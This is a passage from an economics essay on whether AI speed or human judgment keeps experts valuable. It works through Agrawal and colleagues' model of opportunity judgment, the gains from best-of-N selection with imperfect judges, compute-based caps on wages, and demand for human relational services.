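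Other parts of the founder's knowledge would be harder to copy. If she gets difficult claims paid by phoning a particular reviewer and judging from his tone how hard to push, and nobody records the calls, an AI has nothing to learn from. Records can also be missing where they would be most useful. If she never submits the claims that look worst to her, the archive has no evidence of whether she was right about them. And when an insurer changes how it handles claims, the old replies become misleading, while she hears about the change on her next call.

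But these protections depend on how people work now. A hospital could start recording its calls tomorrow, and it has good reason to if the recordings would let it replace an expensive expert. It could also submit a few of the doubtful claims to see what happens. I expect tacit knowledge to hold its value longest where recording is illegal or unwelcome, as in some therapy, or where each case is so unusual that even a complete archive would contain few like it.

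### Someone has to understand the answer

Experts might still have a role even if AI could do all of the problem-solving. The economist Filipe Campante made this argument about mathematics in October 2026, in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*. AI had been solving problems that were extremely hard for people, and many mathematicians feared becoming irrelevant. OpenAI had announced that its agents had found a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had remarked on how hard the proof was to understand. Campante (2026) replies that people can't use knowledge unless they understand it, so they will need experts who can follow what the AI has done. He treats OpenAI's proof as only a claim until other people can verify it.

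Campante's evidence comes from an experiment he and three co-authors ran with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. They asked some of its readers to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. A control group saw only real photographs and said where they were from, with no mention of AI. The readers who had struggled with the fakes trusted the news less afterward, including news in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Yet they visited its site more often and were more likely to remain subscribers.

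This can be rational. Suppose that a reader working alone can judge correctly whether 95 out of 100 pictures are real, and 98 with the newspaper's help. Then convincing fakes arrive, and she gets only 60 right alone and 80 with help. The newspaper has become less reliable, but it now saves her from 20 mistakes instead of 3, so she should be willing to pay more for it. Campante thinks mathematicians are in the newspaper's position. AI is very good at producing work that looks expert, and people who aren't experts can't tell whether it is right.

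In *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, Jarrahi (2026) makes a similar case for other fields. He argues that AI has made answers much easier to produce but no easier to understand or verify. But he worries that newcomers who grow up with AI may not develop enough expertise to check its answers.

The newspaper experiment supports only part of Campante's conclusion. Readers turned to a source they already knew when they became less sure of their own judgment. That may help Tao, whose name people trust, but it is much weaker evidence that an unknown graduate student would benefit. One clear explanation of a proof can serve every mathematician in the world, so many new AI proofs could make a few excellent explainers more valuable without creating work for many others, unless someone is willing to pay for explanations of thousands of results.

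### When a machine can do the checking

Mathematics is also an awkward example for Campante because computers can check proofs. If someone writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can verify every step, so nobody needs to pay a mathematician to look for mistakes. AI systems can now write proofs in this form. Proof checkers make it easier to tell true from false, whereas fakes made it harder for newspaper readers.

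People still have to make sure that the computer checked the right statement. If a definition accidentally counts 1 as a prime number, the program may approve a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Checking the statement and its definitions takes expertise, but usually far less time than checking the whole proof, because they are often much shorter. The program's approval also shows only that the theorem is true, while a mathematician who understands why it is true may see how to use the same idea on another problem. How much anyone will pay for this understanding depends on who uses the theorem next, because an engineer who wants to build on it may need an explanation, while another AI system may not.

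A firm can also vouch for a result without understanding it. When a hospital buys billing software, it wants someone to bear the cost if the claims are wrong. Ledger's founders could offer this because they know the claims are right. But a large company with good insurance could offer a full refund and pay any fines without employing anyone who understands hospital billing. The hospital might well accept, particularly if the large company has more money than Ledger.

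Campante anticipates the objection that we may not need to understand something if we can see that it works. He answers that we know something works only because it has passed tests, so expertise would shift to testing, as in drug trials. This is true, but it concedes much to the advocates of speed. If a test is quick, cheap and reliable, Dash can run it as easily as Ledger can, and more often. Ledger keeps its advantage where choosing the test takes knowledge. Dash might check whether insurers pay its claims within 30 days, and be satisfied when 99 percent are paid. Someone who has worked in a billing office would also check whether the software was charging for treatments that patients never received, because insurers often pay such claims at first and demand the money back after an audit.

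## The case that speed and judgment need each other

A firm with both Dash's speed and Ledger's judgment should beat either one, perhaps by more than the sum of their two advantages. If so, speed and judgment are complements, and cheap AI makes judgment more valuable.

Agrawal and colleagues worked out the argument in a mathematical model published in July 2025. They named it after a phrase from Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, who called computers "bicycles for the mind". A bicycle takes people further for the same effort, but someone still has to decide where to go.

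### A job done in rounds

In the model, a worker improves something in rounds, as a designer might revise a chair. If she sees something worth improving in a round, she decides how much effort to put in, and the attempt succeeds or fails. She stops the first time she sees nothing worth improving.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *g*₀ | Opportunity judgment at the start: her chance of seeing something to improve in the first round |
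| *g* | Opportunity judgment later: the same chance in each round after that |
| *d* | Discount: what a gain is worth if it comes one round later, as a fraction of its worth now |
| *a* | Payoff judgment: her chance of getting the value out of a success |
| *D* | The gain from a success |
| *s* | Implementation skill |
| *T* | Quality of the tool |

In the version that Agrawal and colleagues use to study inequality, an effort of *e* succeeds with probability √(*se* + *T*). Her expected gain from an opportunity, after subtracting her effort, is therefore *aD*√(*se* + *T*) − *e*. She maximizes this gain by adding effort until her chance of success reaches *aDs*/2. Each opportunity is then worth *a*²*D*²*s*/4 + *T*/*s* to her.

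She sees a first opportunity with probability *g*₀, goes on to a second with probability *g*₀*g*, and so on, and each one counts for *d* times as much as the one before. The sum *g*₀(1 + *dg* + (*dg*)² + …) comes to *g*₀/(1 − *dg*), so the value of the whole job is

*V* = [*g*₀/(1 − *dg*)] × [*a*²*D*²*s*/4 + *T*/*s*]

The first bracket is roughly the number of improvements she attempts, and the second is the value of each attempt. Because the two are multiplied, a better tool is worth more to someone who sees more opportunities. The tool's own term, *T*/*s*, is larger for people with less skill because they would need more effort to get the same result by hand, so the tool saves them more work.

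### How a tool can reverse a ranking

Suppose a success brings in $2,000 (*D* = 2, in units of $1,000) and two workers always get its full value (*a* = 1). They don't mind waiting (*d* = 1), and each worker's opportunity judgment is the same in every round. Worker A is good with her hands (*s* = 1) and sees something to improve 60 percent of the time. Worker B has half her skill (*s* = 0.5) but sees something 70 percent of the time.

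That small difference in judgment gives B an average of 2.33 attempts (0.7/0.3) to A's 1.5 (0.6/0.4). A's work is then worth 1.5 + 1.5*T*, and B's about 1.17 + 4.67*T*.

| Tool quality | Value of A's work | Value of B's work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,500 | $1,167 |
| 0.1 | $1,650 | $1,633 |
| 0.2 | $1,800 | $2,100 |

B overtakes A when the tool's quality reaches about 0.105. She is still the worse craftsman, but craftsmanship matters less now, and she has more ideas than A to use the tool on.

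The formula works only while both workers choose to make some effort. B's effort falls to zero at a tool quality of 0.25, and above that the formula gives a negative value for her effort. If we hold her effort at zero instead, she stays ahead of A. At a quality of 1, the tool always succeeds without help, so implementation skill makes no difference. A's work is then worth $3,000 and B's $4,667, and the whole gap comes from how often each of them sees something to improve.

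Something similar may have happened to researchers in machine vision. Agrawal and colleagues cite Teodoridis's 2018 study of Microsoft's Kinect, a motion sensor for the Xbox game console that gave researchers a ready-made vision tool. Specialists in machine vision published less, while generalists who could see uses for the tool gained more.

### Inequality falls, then rises

The gap between A and B shrinks from $333 to zero, then grows again with the other one ahead. Agrawal and colleagues expect inequality across a workforce to follow a similar U-shape as tools improve. At first the tool mostly makes up for weak implementation skill, which narrows the gap between people. Later, little of that difference remains, and the tool mostly multiplies differences in opportunity judgment.

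A and B each have one strength, which makes the reversal easy to see, but the U-shape doesn't depend on that. It also appears among four workers who have every combination of the same skills (1 or 0.5) and chances of seeing an opportunity (60 or 70 percent). Effort is again held at zero where the formula would make it negative.

| Tool quality | Average value of a worker's job | Standard deviation | SD as a share of the average |
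|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,438 | $581 | 40% |
| 0.2 | $2,013 | $527 | 26% |
| 0.5 | $2,793 | $613 | 22% |
| 1 | $3,833 | $833 | 22% |

The spread in incomes, measured in dollars, falls a little and then rises well above where it started. As a share of average income, it falls by almost half and stays there. Agrawal and colleagues derive the U-shape for absolute inequality, and they point out that relative inequality can fall while absolute inequality rises. Someone who expects AI to make judgment more valuable could therefore be right if the gain is measured in dollars but wrong if it is measured relative to average income.

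Inequality falls at first only if implementation skill varies enough compared with opportunity judgment. Call the first bracket of the formula *G*, and let CV be the standard deviation of *G* across workers divided by its average. The condition is

1 + CV² < (average of *s*) × (average of 1/*s*)

The right side is 1 if everyone has the same skill, and it grows as skills spread out. For the four workers it is 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, and the left side is about 1.05, so the condition holds. If their chances of seeing an opportunity were 50 and 80 percent instead, the left side would be 1.36, and better tools would increase inequality from the start. Agrawal and colleagues think this may have happened with computers, and that AI is still in the equalizing phase.

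They also say that the U-shape appears when everyone has equal judgment, but this seems to depend on allowing negative effort. If two people have the same judgment, the more skilled one can always match the other's effort and do at least as well, so a better tool can close the gap between them but never reopen it. The rising half of the U therefore depends entirely on differences in judgment.

A bigger weakness is that the U-shape is hard to prove wrong, because it can fit either a fall or a rise in inequality from AI. We may be on the left side of the U in the first case and on the right in the second. To make a testable prediction, someone would have to measure opportunity judgment separately from skill and say roughly where the turning point is. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that little research measures these skills separately.

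### Why payoff judgment may not gain

In the formula, payoff judgment (*a*) appears only in the term without the tool. A worker who can get the value out of every success therefore gains no more from a better tool than a worker who wastes half of them. This is surprising because someone who knows how to use good results would seem to benefit most from a tool that produces them.

But in this version of the model, the tool doesn't produce more successes. A's attempts always succeed and B's succeed half the time, however good the tool is, because both workers use its whole benefit to reduce their effort. There are therefore no extra successes to which they can apply payoff judgment. Under other assumptions, people might cut their effort so much that they succeed less often than before, which would make the tool worth less to those with better payoff judgment.

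In the paper's medical example, by contrast, a doctor who uses AI to help with diagnosis makes less effort and still gets more diagnoses right. Suppose correct diagnoses rise from 80 to 90 in every 100 patients. A doctor who can treat every disease gives ten more patients the right treatment, while one who can treat only half of them helps five more. If both doctors kept getting 80 right and used the AI only to save effort, it would be worth the same to each. So the value of payoff judgment depends partly on whether people use AI to get more done or to do less work.

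### What faster rounds add

We can also use the model to estimate what speed is worth, although Agrawal and colleagues don't do this. Suppose a round takes a year and a gain a year from now is worth 80 percent of the same gain today, so *d* is 0.8. If AI cuts the round to about 12 weeks, *d* rises to 0.95, and the first bracket of the formula grows by 21 percent for worker A and 31 percent for worker B.

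| Chance of seeing something to improve | First bracket, *d* = 0.8 | First bracket, *d* = 0.95 | Gain from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 4% |
| 60% (A) | 1.15 | 1.40 | 21% |
| 70% (B) | 1.59 | 2.09 | 31% |
| 90% | 3.21 | 6.21 | 93% |

Faster rounds add almost nothing for someone who rarely sees a next step, because she seldom reaches a second round, but they almost double the value of the work for someone who nearly always sees one. Only the later chance, *g*, changes the percentage that speed adds. A better first idea raises the value of the job but leaves that percentage the same. So speed should help a founder more if she keeps noticing what customers struggle with than if she had a single brilliant idea.

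The calculation probably understates the value of speed in a race, since it counts only the benefit of getting gains sooner and leaves out the effect of a rival getting there first. It also holds opportunity judgment fixed, but if Dash's programmers learn from each release, faster rounds would raise *g* as well. In the general version of the model, however, *g* can decline from round to round as good ideas become harder to find, and a faster team runs out of them sooner.

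### Choosing from a thousand tries

A firm can also use speed to make many versions at once and keep the one a judge rates highest. The gain depends on the number of versions and on *r*, the correlation between the judge's ratings and true quality. An *r* of 1 means the ratings are perfect, and 0 means they are useless.

If quality and ratings both follow normal distributions, the expected gain is *r* times the gain from perfect checking. When the judge rates a version 3 SD above average, its expected true quality is only 3*r* SD above average, because part of its high rating is luck. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves the rule for AI systems that choose between programs and notes that animal breeders have long used the same equation. *Quantifying how AI Panels improve precision* (2026), which examines AI ratings of job candidates, traces a closely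 related result to Brogden's 1946 work.

| Tries | Perfect judge | Good judge (*r* = 0.9) | Weak judge (*r* = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 SD | 1.39 SD | 0.62 SD |
| 100 | 2.51 SD | 2.26 SD | 1.00 SD |
| 1,000 | 3.24 SD | 2.92 SD | 1.30 SD |

A good judge choosing from 10 tries gets a better result than a weak judge choosing from 1,000. The weak judge would need more than 2,000 tries to catch up, even though she picks the better of two versions about 63 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the good judge. Lee and colleagues give a similar example with accuracies from real AI judges. A judge that ranks 61.5 percent of pairs correctly needs 907 candidates to match the result that a judge with 79.4 percent accuracy gets from 8.

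The table also shows why speed and judgment are complements here. Going from 10 tries to 1,000 adds 1.53 SD for the good judge and only 0.68 for the weak one, so the extra tries help the good judge more than twice as much. Picking the best result is a kind of payoff judgment. Better tools did not make payoff judgment more valuable in the formula for *V*, but they do here because the firm uses AI to produce more results to choose from, instead of the same results with less work.

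Real judges can be worse at choosing between answers than their overall accuracy suggests. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions. Across all the answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. But much of that correlation came from recognizing which questions tended to get good answers, which doesn't help choose between answers to the same question. Within a question, the correlation was only 0.27, and picking the top-scored answer captured 21 percent of the possible gain.

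GPT-5 captured 21 percent of the possible gain when it scored answers, while the rule would have predicted 27 percent. Landesberg attributes the shortfall mainly to ties, since GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same question the same score about two thirds of the time. In a separate test where it compared two answers directly, it captured 61 percent. So a better way of asking for a judgment can sometimes help more than many extra tries.

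The rule is also too simple for extreme cases, because it assumes that quality has no upper limit and that the judge is as reliable about the most unusual versions as about ordinary ones. If Dash picks the version whose claims insurers pay fastest, it may pick one that bills for treatments patients never received, and this becomes more likely as Dash tries more versions.

### Sharing the judgment

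Dash could solve this problem by hiring one of Ledger's founders. Agrawal and colleagues consider this kind of team, where one person is better at seeing opportunities and the other is better at judging what results are worth. But someone has to control the work between spotting an opportunity and judging the result, and each message between the two people takes time.

If the founder who knows what results are worth is in charge, the person with the ideas has to explain every idea to him. If she is in charge instead, she needs to consult him only about attempts that succeed. That takes fewer messages when most attempts fail, but success then brings her the extra work of consulting him, so she tries less hard. AI tends to reduce differences in implementation skill, which weakens the case for putting the best implementer in charge. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of desktop publishing,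 which moved control from typesetters to editors.

### If AI also sees the opportunities

The main objection to the bicycle model is that it relies on people to see what is worth doing. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) mention this model by name and argue that AI agents are acquiring the judgment it reserves for people. On the tasks in *TasteVal* (2026), an AI system already chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts.

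Agrawal and colleagues consider full automation, but they assume that a machine's judgment is fixed in advance and misses some of the opportunities a person would see. Small shortfalls compound because improvement stops at the first round in which no opportunity is seen. If every attempt succeeds, a person who sees something to improve in 90 percent of rounds makes nine improvements on average, while a machine that sees nine tenths as many opportunities, or 81 percent, makes only 4.3. Since better tools make each of the person's extra opportunities more valuable, Agrawal and colleagues suggest that progress in AI could even make full automation less attractive.

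But this holds only while the machine finds improvements less often than the person does. If it found something to improve in 95 percent of rounds, it would make 19 improvements to the person's nine, and the same compounding would favor the machine.

People could still add something if they saw opportunities that the AI missed. We can extend the example of workers A and B, with a tool quality of 0.2, by assuming that the AI can suggest improvements too.

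| Who sees the opportunities | Value of A's work | Value of B's work |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker alone | $1,800 | $2,100 |
| Only the AI, in 80% of rounds | $4,800 | $3,600 |
| The worker or the AI, which sees one in 50% of rounds, independently of the worker | $4,800 | $5,100 |

When the AI supplies all the ideas, B's better judgment is worth nothing, and A leads again because of her skill. When the AI and the worker find different opportunities, B stays ahead, and each extra idea she has is worth more than before because the job goes on for longer. So we need to know both whether AI can find good opportunities and whether it finds the same ones people do.

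Catalini and colleagues expect checking AI's work to become the scarce skill. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task falls with the cost of computing, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience. This moves the advantage from opportunity judgment to something close to payoff judgment. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because both may miss the same errors.

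That warning is strongest where nobody knows how past decisions turned out. Lee and colleagues trained an AI judge on the actual results of running 5,000 pairs of programs. It picked the better program in 79.4 percent of new comparisons, while general-purpose AI judges did so in 53 to 62 percent. A firm might be able to build a similar judge if it has good records of its results. Without them, it would still need someone with experience.

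Even if people keep the bottleneck tasks, their earnings are uncertain. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, but Gans cautions that the effect on wages is harder to predict once full automation becomes credible. Ledger's founders might do better work every month and still have to accept lower pay, because the hospital could threaten to replace them with an AI system that is almost as good.

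## The case that neither keeps humans ahead for long

Speed and judgment can both make a firm better at its work without making it richer. The price hospitals will pay Ledger depends on their alternatives, and it falls once other firms or machines can do nearly as well. Some business scholars expect rivals to copy any advantage a firm gains from AI. Some growth economists expect the price of computing to limit what anyone pays for human work. Others think people will keep their jobs because buyers like dealing with people, but those jobs may require neither speed nor much expertise.

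### A tool that every rival can rent

Wingate, Burns and Barney (2025) apply a standard test from business strategy in *Why AI Will Not Provide Sustainable Competitive Advantage*. An advantage lasts only if it is valuable, rivals don't have it, and they can't imitate it. AI is valuable, but any firm can rent the models, hire the engineers and read the research, so AI fails the other two conditions.

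Suppose it costs any firm $100 to process a batch of hospital claims, and competition keeps the price near $100. If one firm, Dash, is the only one with an AI system that cuts its cost to $60, it can charge $99 and keep $39. Once a rival, Ledger, rents the same system, each firm can win customers by undercutting the other until the price is close to $60 and the hospitals get the saving. Neither firm can then give up the AI, because its costs would go back to $100.

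If Ledger's records of past claims let it do the work for $50 a batch, it can charge just under $60 and keep almost $10 for as long as Dash has nothing similar. Wingate, Burns and Barney call such remaining differences "residual heterogeneity". Their example is startups that build AI therapists on the same few models. The products will perform about equally well, so the winner may be the firm with the best business relationships or the most referrals.

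Skeptics disagree about whether data is one of the things that rivals can't copy. Wingate, Burns and Barney doubt that it is, because they expect AI models to need less and less data to learn a new task. The consultancy McKinsey takes the opposite view in *From AI table stakes to AI advantage*, citing Amazon, which used its records of what people browse and buy to build an advertising business with $68 billion in revenue in 2025. Both could be right, since a few thousand old claims might teach Dash's AI most of an insurer's rules, but no small sample can show what a particular shopper wants today.

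Licenses and reputations are harder to copy than software, but they often belong to the firm. If hospitals choose Ledger because of its name, its owners collect the profit, and its staff share in it only if they could leave and take the customers with them.

Some of the article's other claims are too strong. It lists chip factories among the technologies that no longer give anyone an advantage, yet only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. It also recommends relying on human creativity because AI can't solve arbitrary problems, but AI has since solved problems that were extremely hard for mathematicians. That progress weakens the article's advice more than its argument, because rivals can rent a creative AI too.

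A better objection is that firms differ in how well they use the same tool. In *Democratizing Generative AI for Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, Costa, Aparício and Aparício (2026) argue that the benefit depends on training, habits and cooperation between departments, which outsiders can't easily copy. They offer a framework without data, but an experiment with startups suggests that firms can learn to get more from the same AI. Similarly, McKinsey found that leading banks pulled further ahead by integrating digital tools and AI into everything a customer does with the bank, while the spread of mobile apps between 2018 and 2022 did not widen their lead.

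Such an advantage could last for years in a large company with old habits. It is less secure in a small one like Ledger, because Dash could hire two of its employees and learn how they work. And if AI tools become easier to use, skill in using them will be less of an advantage.

### How the cost of computing caps pay

A worker whose skill no rival firm can copy may still face competition from a machine. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as knowing how to do all valuable work with a finite amount of computing. Employers in this economy won't pay a worker more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. If replacing an hour of her work takes α units of computing and each unit costs *A*, her hourly pay can't stay above *A* × α.

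Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Suppose a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that replacing a worker takes as much computing as a brain does. Replacing her would then take between 10 and 1,000 chips. Invented rental prices for the chips give the following caps on her pay.

| Chips needed to replace the worker | Most she can earn if a chip costs $2 an hour | Most she can earn if a chip costs $0.20 an hour |
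|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20 an hour | $2 an hour |
| 100 | $200 an hour | $20 an hour |
| 1,000 | $2,000 an hour | $200 an hour |

Suppose a hospital worker earns $40 an hour, and her pay is capped at the cost of the 100 chips needed to replace her. The cap doesn't affect her while each chip costs $2 an hour, but it halves her pay when the price falls to 20 cents. Better algorithms could also lower the cap by reducing the number of chips needed. Her years of training and the hospital's need for the work don't change it. In Restrepo's model, the cap eventually settles above zero, because algorithms reach a limit and the computing always has other productive uses.

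Restrepo divides work into two kinds. An economy needs more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, to keep growing. It can grow without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics. Machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, but only because they charge less than the machines would cost.

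Once that happens, growth no longer raises pay. Suppose it would take 100 units of computing to replace everyone, and the economy's machines have 100 units too. Workers can then earn at most half of all income. If the machines grow to 9,900 units, workers can earn at most 1 percent, even though nobody's pay has fallen. That much growth may take a while. Restrepo puts the capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate. If each brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the low estimate, eight billion brains have 80,000 times that capacity. Computing would have to double about 16 times to match them, or about 23 times at the high estimate.

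Restrepo thinks that workers as a group would still earn more than in an economy without AGI. If they didn't, some of them could set up a zone without the machines and produce what they used to. But this argument holds only if computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If machine owners bid up the price of land, people in the zone may be unable to afford the fields they used to farm. Barnett (2025) warns of a much worse outcome in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, add that today's economy is already partly automated, so someone who now earns a good living from the tasks that machines can't do could lose a lot from full automation, even if workers would be better off than with no automation.

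If AI can already do an expert's work but the computing costs too much, her pay moves toward the cap gradually as computing gets cheaper. If computing is plentiful and only a method is missing, she may earn a large premium until someone finds the method, and then lose the premium immediately. So a student can't conclude from high pay that a rare skill is safe.

### What comparative advantage does and doesn't guarantee

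A common reply to such worries is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. The idea comes from the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, and it holds even if machines are better at everything.

| | Bills in an hour | Appeals in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 1 |

The AI could produce 10 bills in the time it takes to write one appeal. The person gives up only one bill for each appeal she writes. Appeals are therefore her comparative advantage, and the two produce more in total if she writes appeals and leaves the bills to the AI.

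But an hour of her work saves only a tenth of an hour of the AI's time. Nobody will pay her more than $5 an hour if the AI costs $50 an hour, or more than 10 cents if it costs $1. Her comparative advantage is the same in both cases. It determines which job she should do, but not whether she can live on the pay. At 10 cents an hour, an employer might not bother to hire her.

Restrepo points out that comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialize, either. If hospitals want more appeals than people can write, the AI writes the rest, so an appeal costs as much as the AI time needed to write it. If people can write more appeals than hospitals want, they compete with each other and the price may be even lower. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people to horses, which we still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in much smaller numbers than before cars.

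### How long computing might stay scarce

These limits may not matter much for decades if computing stays expensive. Thompson and colleagues note that microprocessors' performance per dollar improved by 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. Chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of tasks that computer vision can already do, which estimates that people would remain cheaper than automation for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

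That estimate must depend on tasks that are extremely expensive to automate. If costs halve every year, a machine that costs 1,000 times as much as a worker becomes cheaper than the worker within ten years. The gap might be larger for a small business that would need a custom-built system, but it probably isn't for an office worker who does the same job as a million others.

Forecasts of slow progress can also turn out to be wrong. Thompson and colleagues cited ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether AI can work out and apply unfamiliar rules. The best system at the time scored 16 percent, while people averaged 62 percent. Later AI systems have scored much higher.

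Still, better AI can make computing more valuable, even as the cost of solving any one problem falls. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast said in June 2026 that the H100, a chip widely used for AI, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. As models improve, people find more valuable uses for the same chip. This would keep workers in the $2 column of the table of caps for longer.

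### When buyers want a person

Imas, who is now Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, considers a future in which machines can produce most things more cheaply than people. He expects people to still have work because spending would move to the relational sector. This shift would come mainly from an income effect. As people get richer, they spend a growing share of their money on things that used to be luxuries.

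Suppose a household has $50,000 a year and spends $40,000 on ordinary goods and $10,000 on relational services, such as tutoring, therapy and restaurant meals. If AI cuts the price of the goods by three quarters, the same goods cost $10,000 and the household has $30,000 left over. If it spends half of that on more goods and half on more services, it buys two and a half times as many goods as before, yet services rise from 20 to 50 percent of its budget. This assumes the household still has $50,000, and it may not if its members have lost their jobs to the same AI.

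Farming went through a similar change. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do today, because food got cheaper and people spent the savings on other things. Imas cites a 2021 study in which Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices. He also notes that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

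This evidence shows that richer people buy more services, but not that they want a human to provide them. Imas bases that second claim partly on an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent and that of an AI-made print by 21 percent. He thinks buyers see anything made by AI as easy to reproduce. By his count, the more relational parts of the American economy already employ nearly 50 million people.

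A job could be relational even if AI does nearly all of it. On the podcast, Imas gave the example of patients who would pay extra for a doctor to deliver the diagnosis and support them, after AI had done everything else. That would keep the doctor employed, but it might not preserve the return to her medical training. If patients mainly want someone kind in the room, that person could have much less schooling.

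### Trammell's doubts

Philip Trammell, head of economics at Epoch, agrees that human services could take over the economy in principle. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he imagines a person who can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human services. If she consumes *K* of the goods and *L* of the services, her satisfaction is 10(1 − e⁻ᴷ) + (1 − e⁻ᴸ). Human time is limited, so we can hold *L* at 1 while machines keep increasing *K*.

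| Machine-made goods per person (*K*) | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

People eventually have so many machine-made goods that one more is worth almost nothing to them. The goods become so cheap that people spend nearly all their money on services provided by humans, even though they could live happily without those services.

But Trammell expects this not to happen, because people keep inventing new goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. If new inventions raise the limit of 10 as fast as the quantity of goods grows, a similar formula gives the opposite result. When both grow from 10 to 100, the share going to human services drops from 9 percent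 to 1 percent.

Human services also take up the buyer's time. A rider can take only one taxi at a time, so someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if it's free. Some riders do seem to prefer driverless taxis. In *As the race for autonomy heats up, data shows Google's Waymo costs more*, Molla reports that Waymo's driverless rides in San Francisco cost 31 percent more on average than comparable Uber rides and 41 percent more than Lyft rides, though part of that premium may be due to novelty.

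Imas replies that singers are the wrong comparison, since the relational sector also includes teachers, nurses and therapists. He concedes that labor's share of income may fall, and claims only that the relational sector will remain substantial. Trammell thinks wages could rise even while labor's share falls toward zero. So they disagree more about how much of the economy's income jobs will bring than about whether people will have them. Imas says economists lack the data to settle this, because nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human in each kind of job.

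### Whether buyers pay for what they say they value

The limited evidence suggests that people overstate their taste for human work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people read the beginning of a story written by GPT-4. Half were led to think the author Jason Brown had written it, and the rest knew an AI had. Those who knew rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower, but both groups were willing to give up almost the same amount of money, and do almost the same amount of work, to read the ending. This was true even of the more than one-third of participants who said they would pay more for human writing.

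The stakes were small (at most 50 cents), and the readers had already started the story. Anyone can also copy a story, so it lacks the exclusivity that raised the price of Imas's human-made prints. A teacher who knows your child might keep more of her value than a novelist. Whether AI is mentioned seems to matter too. In research described by Columbia Business School, people did not value an artwork more highly when they judged it without reference to AI, but human artists could gain from the comparison when AI art was mentioned.

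Buyers who do care must also be able to tell what a person made. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) works out when buyers can trust a label. Suppose they will pay $20 extra for a handmade bowl, and certifying one costs the potter $5. If faking the certificate costs a factory $50, the factory would lose money by doing it. But if AI cuts the cost of a convincing fake to $10, factories will fake it, buyers will stop trusting the label, and the potter will no longer get the extra $20.

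### If judgment itself becomes abundant

Lauri Lovén, a computer scientist at the University of Oulu, argues in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) that competent-looking judgment is now abundant, because AI ranks job applicants, reviews scientific papers and drafts legal briefs at almost no cost. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb had expected human judgment to stay scarce as prediction became cheaper. Lovén instead expects four other things to become scarce: verified claims, the authority to have a judgment accepted, reliable records of who or what produced it, and a community's willingness to accept decisions made by AI.

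A license can therefore stay valuable after AI makes the judgment behind it cheap. Suppose AI writes a medical report for $2 and a doctor reads it in five minutes, but the hospital pays $200 because only a licensed doctor may sign it. Restrepo's cap doesn't apply here, because the law prevents the hospital from using the AI alone. But most of what the doctor earns comes from the license, and Lovén expects such arrangements to be politically unstable. Hospitals would have a strong reason to lobby to change the law.

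A month later, in *AI-augmented science and the new institutional scarcities*, Lovén described what has become easy to produce as a "counterfeit" of judgment. A journal can stop asking experts to review scientific papers if an AI's reviews are as good as theirs, but if the reviews only look as good, the journal needs an expert to find the bad ones.

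## Whether AI narrows the gap between novices and experts

Suppose Ledger hires a trainee who has never worked in a hospital and gives her the AI system that its founders use. If she soon handles claims almost as well as they do, hospitals have less reason to pay extra for the founders' fifteen years of experience. If the system helps the founders more than her, their advantage grows. Researchers have compared how much AI helps novices and experts in customer support, consulting, law, programming and student debating. They have found that it narrows the gap in some cases and widens it in others.

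### Early experiments favored the novice

The best-known early study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30 to 34 percent more, while the most experienced gained little. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, adds that the quality of the most experienced agents' work fell slightly. If a novice resolved two problems an hour and an experienced agent three, a 30 percent gain for only the novice would close more than half of the gap.

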